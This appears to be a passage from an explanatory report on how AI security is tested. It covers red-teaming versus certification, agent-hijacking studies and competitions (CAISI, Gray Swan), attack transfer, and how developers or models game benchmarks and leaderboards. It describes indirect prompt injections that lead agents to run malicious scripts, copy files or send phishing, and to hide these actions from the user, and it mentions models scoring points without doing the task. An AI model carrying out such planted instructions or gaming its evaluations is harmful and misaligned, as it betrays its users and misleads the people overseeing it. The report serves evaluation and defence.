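Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a working attack exists ($h=0.5$), then reads a red-team report that says "We found no successful attack." If the report came from a hurried team with a 20% chance of finding an attack if one exists, the probability falls only to about 44%. If the same sentence came from a thorough team with a 90% chance, the probability falls to 9%.

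Nobody knows $d$ exactly, but a report can help readers estimate it by stating who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had and what they tried.

This is less of a problem in conformity testing because its conclusions are narrower. If the assistant asks for proof of identity under the specified conditions, the laboratory has directly observed the required behavior.

### The same applications, tested three ways

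NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot put the same AI applications through preset prompts, red teaming and field testing. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST built the pilot around three deliberately harmless tasks, each standing in for something more serious:

- In TV Spoilers, the application should discuss a series without giving away its plot. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
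- In Meal Planner, it should respect the user's dietary needs. Failures here stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it should give accurate travel advice. Failures stood in for a model's habit of stating falsehoods confidently.

An application could violate its guardrails by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, so it could not do well simply by refusing everything.

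Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing would confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming would stress the applications, and field testing would find out how people ordinarily use AI. NIST (2025) lists 16 preset prompts for model testing: three on television, eight on meals and five on travel. They include requests for a barbecue menu that allows for a nut allergy and a route that suits a friend in a wheelchair. Model testing was the closest ARIA came to conformity testing, although GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme does not certify anything.

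The non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited members of the public for the red teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone aged 18 or over living in the United States could join, and that 457 people enrolled. The exercise ran online in September and October 2024. Participants tried to make three language models violate their guardrails as often as possible.

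Field testers, by contrast, used the applications for their own purposes, such as planning a trip, for as long as they needed. Then they filled in a questionnaire.

The published scores come from far fewer people than enrolled. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents results for three of the applications, based on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and expert annotations of 196 sessions. It converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a higher risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

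| Testing level | Pathfinder, application A | TV Spoilers, application B | Meal Planner, application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The columns cannot be ranked against one another because each covers a different application and task. Each level of testing produced the worst score for one application. The travel planner scored worst in red-teaming, the television application in field testing, and the meal planner under preset prompts. An organisation that had run only one of the three levels would have missed the worst result for two applications.

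The travel planner received the lowest possible risk score for basic functionality, quality of response and up-to-date information when tested with preset prompts. Annotators found guardrail violations, unnatural dialogue and superfluous information in the red-team and field sessions.

Field testers of the television application found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Their answers about whether it had revealed spoilers gave a risk score of 0.0, but annotators who read field sessions scored guardrail violations at 3.26. The difference may be due to chance because there were so few testers, but it suggests that users do not always notice, or mind, what an assessor counts as a failure. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the guardrails worked.

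The meal planner scored 6.30 under preset prompts but 2.03 on the field testers' own impressions. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators caught, that the model may handle single automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. They also note that the high scores came from small samples.

The scores in the red-teaming row combine guardrail violations with qualities such as how natural the dialogue was, and they are mostly averages, so they should not be read as attack success rates. The annotators' scores for guardrail violations alone measure security more closely. On these, red teaming scored higher than field testing for all three applications: 3.87 against 3.42 for travel, 5.40 against 3.26 for television and 4.24 against 2.50 for meals. One would expect this if people break guardrails more often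 when they try to, but Greenberg and colleagues had not yet accounted for measurement uncertainty.

The scores also leave out how hard an attack was. In NIST's questionnaire, red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took to cause a violation. Greenberg and colleagues used only the number of successes in their scores, so a guardrail that failed at once could get the same score as one that failed after an hour's work.

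Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult. Annotators entered 964 risk assessments across the whole pilot, and in 741 of them they considered whether the application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445, and could not tell in the other 111 (15%). Red teamers can choose their own methods, but someone still has to define what counts as a successful attack before they start.

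NIST has since turned the approach into a guide for other organisations, the ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual, which NIST lists under September 2026.

### Schemes that combine the procedures

Security certification has long used both procedures on the same product. Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT security, separates functional tests (ATE) from vulnerability assessment (AVA). *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a briefing from the evaluation laboratory atsec, shows this division for products built from several certified parts. Functional testing establishes that the combined product meets its functional requirements, while vulnerability assessment examines whether an attacker could exploit its flaws in the intended environment.

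For example, an evaluator doing functional tests on a smart card might enter three wrong PINs and check that the card locks. The same evaluator doing vulnerability analysis could try to extract the secret key without using the PIN. The attack potential, a score for how much an attack demands of the attacker, limits the effort that goes into this analysis.

A developer normally starts by applying for a certificate, often because customers demand one. The developer writes a security target, which states the product's security requirements, and a licensed laboratory evaluates the product against it. Vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, the evaluator surveys known vulnerabilities and needs little more than the product, its security target, its manuals and public information. At the highest, the evaluator uses the product's full design and implementation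 to perform an "advanced methodical" analysis, which assumes an attacker with high attack potential.

ETSI is inconsistent about which levels require penetration testing. Its overview requires it at the higher levels, but its table of evaluators' tasks requires it at all five, starting with attackers of basic potential. Either way, the certificate is for resistance up to a stated level, which is more informative than "secure".

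The levels have not always required the same work everywhere. The Swedish certification body CSEC found that the common evaluation methodology of the time had no method for AVA_VAN.5, so it supplied its own guidelines in *Scheme Note 11* (2013). Laboratories in other countries could have used different methods for the same level, which made the most demanding tests the hardest to compare.

The February 2025 consolidated version of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (European Union, 2025) defines three assurance levels for certificates, based partly on the attackers they address. At the "basic" level, a certification scheme may let manufacturers assess their own low-risk products. At the "substantial" level, the evaluation must address attackers with "limited skills and resources". The evaluator checks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests that the security functions work correctly. Only the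 "high" level, which concerns attackers with "significant skills and resources", requires penetration testing to assess resistance to skilled attackers.

Certification under the Act is voluntary unless another law requires it. Conformity assessment bodies normally issue the certificates, but at the "high" assurance level the national cybersecurity authority must issue them, approve each one or delegate the task. Certificate holders must report any vulnerabilities found later that may affect compliance, and the authority can withdraw certificates for products that no longer comply. These rules partly make up for a certificate describing a product only as it was on the day of the evaluation.

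EUCC, the main scheme under the Act, brings Common Criteria into EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires vulnerability assessment and independent functional testing for every product, and rules out self-assessment. ETSI places AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 at "substantial" and the three levels above them at "high". If ETSI's table of tasks is right, even a "substantial" EUCC certificate involves some penetration testing, which is more than the Act's minimum. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace the Act.

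Banking regulators went further towards red teaming. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. Supervisors select the firms based on their importance and risk, and approve the scope of each test. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the live systems that support the firm's critical functions, and the staff who defend those systems do not know about the test. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

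Firms can use their own testers under certain conditions, but they must hire external testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always do so. Afterwards the firm submits its main findings and a plan to fix the problems, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive this attestation whether or not the testers reached its payment system. Because the test has no pass or fail result, a bank has less reason to prefer weak testers, though it may still try to keep the scope narrow.

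### Certified chips that researchers later broke

Certification can miss flaws even when it includes attack testing. The chips inside identity cards and login tokens go through some of the most demanding evaluations under Common Criteria, yet these evaluations missed two flaws in products from the German chipmaker Infineon.

Nemec and colleagues described the first, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). An Infineon software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used system in which each user shares a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The keys are made from large prime numbers that should be random, but the library's primes followed a hidden pattern, which made it feasible to compute a private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for each 2,048-bit key, a common length. Estonia had to suspend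 the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with Common Criteria certificates and in devices validated under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic modules. Evaluators of such chips examine the design, test the functions and try physical attacks. The faulty keys encrypted and signed correctly, so they would have passed functional tests. The evaluators missed a statistical pattern across many keys. Some of the same researchers had already noticed signs of it from outside by comparing large numbers of public keys from different devices.

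The scope of certification may be part of the explanation. German certification reports for such chips commonly stated that the procedure had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. Whether that excuses a weak key generator is debatable, but a buyer who read only the certificate would not have known about this limit.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in September 2024, is harder to excuse in this way. Another Infineon library leaked information while it computed digital signatures, because the duration of one arithmetic step depended on a secret number. Roche recovered the private key of a YubiKey 5, a popular login token, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need to hold the token for several minutes, open it, and have expert knowledge and about €10,000 of equipment. Yubico, the token's maker, could not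 update the tokens it had already sold, so their owners could not carry out the repair step of a red-team assessment.

Evaluations at this level normally include measuring a chip's emissions, so the evaluators were looking for the right kind of attack, but they overlooked one step of the calculation. By Roche's count, the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

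Those 80 evaluations were almost certainly not 80 independent searches of even modest quality. If each had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been $0.95^{80}$, or less than 2%. Many evaluators probably relied on earlier results for the same library, or used similar methods and trusted the same step. Counting certificates therefore exaggerates how much effort went into the search. Buyers of AI products have the same reason for concern when several red teams run the same toolkit against one underlying model.

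ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a competent, well-documented search can miss a flaw that outsiders find with a different approach. They do not show that the evaluations were worthless, since laboratories also find flaws that developers repair before a certificate is issued. The public rarely hears of these flaws, so nobody can work out how often a high-level evaluation catches a serious one.

### Red teaming as security theatre

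Certification laboratories work to a stated level, but much AI red teaming does not, and critics have called it "security theatre", a display of protection that adds little. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. The exercises differed in their threat models (some had none), what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what was done about the results. Feffer and colleagues consider red teaming a valuable idea for a broad family of evaluations, but they object to presenting it as an answer to every regulatory concern about whether a model is safe.

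They also offer a partial remedy: a bank of questions to guide how organisations plan and report an exercise. The claim "We red-teamed the assistant" is too vague to refute. A supplier could instead report that three experienced testers with ordinary customer accounts spent ten days trying to obtain other customers' balances, succeeded twice, and failed in five further days of testing after repairs. A buyer could then compare this with another supplier's report, judge whether ten days was enough, and notice that nobody tested what a dishonest employee could do.

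Kennedy and colleagues accept that red teaming is no "silver bullet". They address the criticism that in-house teams know too much about the system, share the developer's idea of harm and lack diversity. Public recruitment brings in people who disagree with the developer about what counts as harm, but it does not guarantee that any of them can attack a system as well as a professional.

Red-team findings don't help buyers if they stay private. After the online ARIA exercise, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a two-day follow-up at a security conference in October 2024, choosing red teamers from the 30 highest scorers. Four companies or other owners submitted AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 participants found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. When the article appeared in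 2025, the government had not published the report on the exercise, reportedly for political reasons. The systems' owners may have learned a good deal, but a buyer could not tell which failures mattered or whether anyone had fixed them.

Better reporting also does not improve the search itself. The laboratories that evaluated Infineon's chips had defined goals, a stated class of attacker and detailed reports, but still missed both flaws. Clear goals and full reports let outsiders see how far the testers looked, which makes it harder to pass off a weak search as a strong one.

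## Why fixed security tests lose their value against attackers who adapt

A successful red team produces a list of attacks that worked. Running the same list on every new product is inexpensive and gives buyers a score they can compare. But developers can also train a model to resist the attacks on the list, which improves its score whether or not the model has become harder to attack in other ways.

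### How an attack set wears out

Suppose a security firm publishes 100 attacks on banking assistants, and 40 of them work on one bank's assistant. The developer adds all 100 to the training data, each with the correct response, and the next version resists every one. That version may have learned a general rule, such as treating a customer's letter as information and never as instructions. Or it may only recognise the phrasing of these 100 attacks, in which case an attacker who rephrases one will get through. The attack success rate on the published set is 0% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

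Training a model on a published set of attacks makes those attacks succeed less often, and a fixed test includes no others. An adaptive attacker will look for the best unpublished attack, whose success rate may or may not fall. This problem arises even without cheating, because a responsible developer ought to repair known weaknesses. Deliberately tuning a model to a benchmark is an additional problem.

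OpenAI's recent models may be an example. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attack model whose attacks OpenAI has used to train every release since GPT-5.3. One kind of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which reach the model in the prompt itself. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several tests of indirect attacks, which reach the model through material it reads.

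Anthropic, a competitor, found almost no improvement in July 2026 when it tested the same model on indirect attacks that people had written for a competition. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures cover different kinds of attack and different numbers of attempts, so they don't contradict each other. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would probably expect a bigger improvement on the competition's attacks than Anthropic found.

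A model can also resist attacks only in the settings that researchers usually attack. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, rewrote published types of attack by hand and tried them on web-browsing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 multi-step attempts worked, so the success rate of those attacks is below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. In a test of coding agents, hand-written attacks on the same two models succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban argues that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, the target of most published attacks.

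### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who worked on image classifiers learned this some years earlier. They kept publishing defences against adversarial examples, in their case slightly altered images, and the defences did well in their own tests. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven relied on an effect that hampered the standard attacks without removing the underlying errors. Attacks designed around that effect defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

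The rule that followed is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against that defence by someone who knows how it works, but this is easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry got past all 13 of the newer defences they chose to examine. Most of the designers had tried to test their defences this way but had not attacked them hard enough. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences they tested, including several whose designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

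Newer models are harder to break, but adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from programs that revised an attack after seeing the model's answer.

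### CAISI's agent-hijacking study

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a government laboratory then called the US AI Safety Institute. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker.

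CAISI used AgentDojo, the hijacking benchmark from ETH Zurich. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task from its user and puts an attacker's instructions in material the agent must read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The scenarios are set in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. This model was among the best on AgentDojo and resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version did. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

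CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks against this model on a random sample of the workspace tasks, then measured them on held-out workspace tasks. Without that split, they could have fitted an attack to the quirks of a few tasks. Their strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same in both measurements, so the increase of 70 percentage points came entirely from better attacks.

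The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had developed them only for the workspace. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the target system. This weakens a common defence of low scores, that an outsider would not know how a company has set up its agent.

AgentDojo's coverage of harms was also out of date. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding three attacker tasks: running a malicious program on the user's computer, copying the user's cloud files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three. A benchmark that omits such tasks doesn't test whether an agent would carry them out, however good its attacks are.

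CAISI reported separate results for five of the attacker's tasks. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and the harmless ones were not always the easiest. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and could enable further attacks. Stealing and deleting the user's largest files worked less often but would do far more damage than an unwanted email. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%, so a test that allows only one attempt understates the risk wherever an attacker can easily try again.

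The study covers one benchmark and one model, which is now long out of date. CAISI's account gives no attack budget for the red team, so a buyer cannot tell from the 81% figure how much work such an attack takes. The comparison between known and new attacks still carries over to newer agents. An evaluator who ran only the known attacks would have reported a figure about one-seventh of what a motivated team could achieve.

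### Two public competitions

A small team can think of only so many attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, draws on more people by running public competitions in which anyone can attack AI models for prize money. AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute have sponsored these competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every kind of scenario. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly to the agent.

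Zou and colleagues chose 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART. With ten attempts per scenario, these attacks succeeded in nearly every scenario against most of the 19 models tested, including models that had not been in the competition. The organisers decided to keep the leaderboard private and update it regularly, so that developers could not fit their models to it.

Even so, TechFeed reported in August 2026 that a newer benchmark had replaced ART because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the old one. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had been far from a perfect score on what appears to be the same benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Secrecy may stop a developer from training on the exact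 attacks, but models can still improve until the old attacks no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

The next competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026), concentrated on hijacking. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do the harmful thing, and nearly all scenarios now also required that the agent's final reply give the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent checking a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

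Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rates below cover 37 of the scenarios because the organisers left out four that came from a trial round.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). General ability explained little of this difference. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test ($r=-0.31$, $p=0.3$), and the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

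Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, even though the success rate was only 0.5%. The number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. It would have levelled off if participants had been running out of ideas, so they would probably have broken more scenarios in a longer competition.

### Attacks that transfer between models

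After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on robust ones. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models.

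Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting some basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses. Attacks transferred in the same direction in the 2025 competition, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, 44 attacks is a small number, and participants could try an idea on one model and adapt it for another, which would exaggerate transfer. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and many failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten.

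CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way transfer. A fixed test built from attacks collected on weak models will make a strong model look almost invulnerable. The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but had not worked on any of the closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). This makes the attacks fairly safe to publish but nearly useless for testing a leading closed model.

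One participant in the competition wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If that person had not signed up, a benchmark built from the competition might have lacked its most widely effective attack.

### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan now repeats the hijacking competition with new scenarios. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The largest so far began in October 2026. It offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

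The benchmark that replaced ART consists of attacks from the first-quarter round. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, when reporting the results, warned that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". So it also tested its models against attackers that improve through practice. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks from professional red teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows results for models that reason at length before answering. The last three columns show results without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

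| Model | Fixed attack set: chance of success within 15 attempts | Coding: scenarios broken | Computer use: scenarios broken | Browser: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

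Claude Sonnet 5 looked like the weakest of the four models on the fixed set but was the strongest in the coding and browser tests. Claude Mythos 5 did more than twice as well as Sonnet 5 on the fixed set, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. The fixed score would therefore have been a poor guide for a buyer choosing a browsing agent, though attackers' adaptation may not explain the whole reversal, because the tests also differ in their tasks.

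The coding test was only partly adaptive, because Shade had practised on earlier models and then reused what it had learned on the new ones. Attacks on weaker models often fail on stronger ones, so an attacker that practised on Claude Opus 5 itself might break more than 13 scenarios. But Shade also had an advantage that real attackers seldom have, because it had practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used for the test.

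The models have clearly improved. Claude Opus 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 in every column, and in September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the competition benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) sensibly argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

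### Who enters a competition, and why

Competitions measure how well a model resists the people who enter them. In both the 2025 competition and the one published in 2026, the prize pool was roughly $90 per participant, less than a criminal group would expect to earn from attacking a bank. The 2025 prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Prizes for volume encourage participants to reuse a working attack on easy targets, whereas a thief might spend months on one valuable target. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

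The pool of attackers changes too. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a talented lawyer from Melbourne. If success rates fall from one round to the next, the models may have become more secure, or fewer skilled attackers may have taken part.

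The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also turned off the filters that some companies place around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-attempt attacks.

That is reasonable for information but not for skill. In a replica of the competition, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 and succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it had not trained on, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the system's average success rate on the competition's scenarios was higher than people's. A success rate from human volunteers can therefore be far too low within months, even if the model does not change.

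### What fixed tests are still good for

An old attack that works again is conclusive evidence of a problem. Developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and a change can undo an earlier repair. Running every known attack after each update is an easy way to catch this. Real attackers also copy published methods to save effort, so a product that fails against a well-known attack is at risk even from unskilled attackers.

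Fixed tests also make comparisons fairer in one respect, because every model faces the same attacks. In a competition, participants decide which models to attack and how hard to try. Reflection AI, which makes the open-weight model Beam, planted the same message in the material that 11 models had to read. In its version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% to 43.4%. A buyer could use these results to rule out the worst models but not to rank the best ones, since five of the 11 scored below 1%, including two at 0.0%.

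A fixed test is useful for checking a single repair. When Reflection AI added a short instruction telling the agent to ignore orders in the material it reads, Beam's hijack rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, and its success on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. Because the attack stayed the same, the instruction is the likely cause. Reflection AI says these results cover one fixed attack, not attackers who adapt. Gray Swan's Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, still found a working hijack of Beam in most of the scenarios it tried.

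## When developers or models adapt to the test

Developers and models can adapt to a test, just as outside attackers can. A developer may tune a product to the test's questions, submit many versions and publish the best score, or give the examiner a product that customers never get. A model may find a way to score points without doing the task. An examiner therefore has to treat both as possible adversaries and ask what they could learn about the test.

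Volkswagen wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing a US emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. To sell cars in the United States, manufacturers had to meet emission limits in a laboratory procedure with fixed parameters. The software detected the procedure from steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Routine follow-up tests missed this. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that regulators learned of it from university researchers who had measured emissions on the road. The European Commission made an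 on-road test mandatory for new car models from September 2017, alongside the laboratory test.

### How a hidden test set leaks

Keeping the answers secret does not fully protect a test if people can submit repeatedly and see their scores. In many machine-learning contests, contestants submit lists of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that a contestant can climb such a leaderboard without looking at the questions.

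Take a hidden set of 1,000 yes/no items. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject could do the following:

1. Fill in 100 answer sheets at random, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Invert every sheet that scored below half, changing each yes to no and each no to yes. A score of 490 becomes 510.
3. For each item, give the answer that the majority of the 100 sheets now give.

The final sheet will get about 600 of the 1,000 items right. Blum and Hardt's version, which discards the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them, would get about 570. On new items the same method does no better than a coin toss, so the gain reflects no real improvement.

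The attack works because each score gives a little information about the answers. A random sheet gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. Inverting the sheets that score below 500 raises the average to about 512.6, so each sheet's answer to a given item has about a 51.3% chance of being right. The majority answer across 100 such sheets is right about 60% of the time.

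With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, each sheet's advantage over guessing is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, because luck makes up a smaller share of the score on a longer test. Adding up the votes multiplies the signal by $k$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{k}$. As long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the gain over 50% is therefore

$$\text{gain}\approx\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With $k = 100$ submissions and $n = 1{,}000$ test items, the gain is 10 percentage points. Four times as many submissions would roughly double it, while ten times as many items would cut it to about 3 points. Rounding the scores helps little. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ even if the reported scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3 percentage points here.

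Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. If a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Most random sheets then reveal almost nothing, and every improvement makes the next one harder to achieve by luck. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is very likely to stay within the order of

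$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

however the contestant chooses the submissions. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so making many more of them barely helps. Blum and Hardt also redesigned their attack to exploit the Ladder, and it still produced only a small bias. The price is that honest contestants get less feedback.

A contestant with several accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the simpler precaution of basing the final ranking only on items for which the organisers never reported a score.

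A leak may go unexploited. In a real contest with 200 teams and 1,785 scored submissions, Blum and Hardt found little sign that contestants had fitted their answers to the public leaderboard. The number of submissions limits how far a score could be inflated, but the actual inflation may be much smaller.

### Publishing the best of many scores

AI developers can benefit from repeated submissions without reconstructing any answers. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

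The highest of several measured scores is usually too high, because luck affects every measurement. If a company submits 27 identical models with a true score of 1,200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 1,220 on average.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

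Companies that test more versions also collect more visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Some of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but their affiliation doesn't change the statistical problem. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time.

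### Answers in the training data

A developer can also adapt to a test by accident, if its answers end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, was for a time the standard measure of models' coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or the original programmers' solutions.

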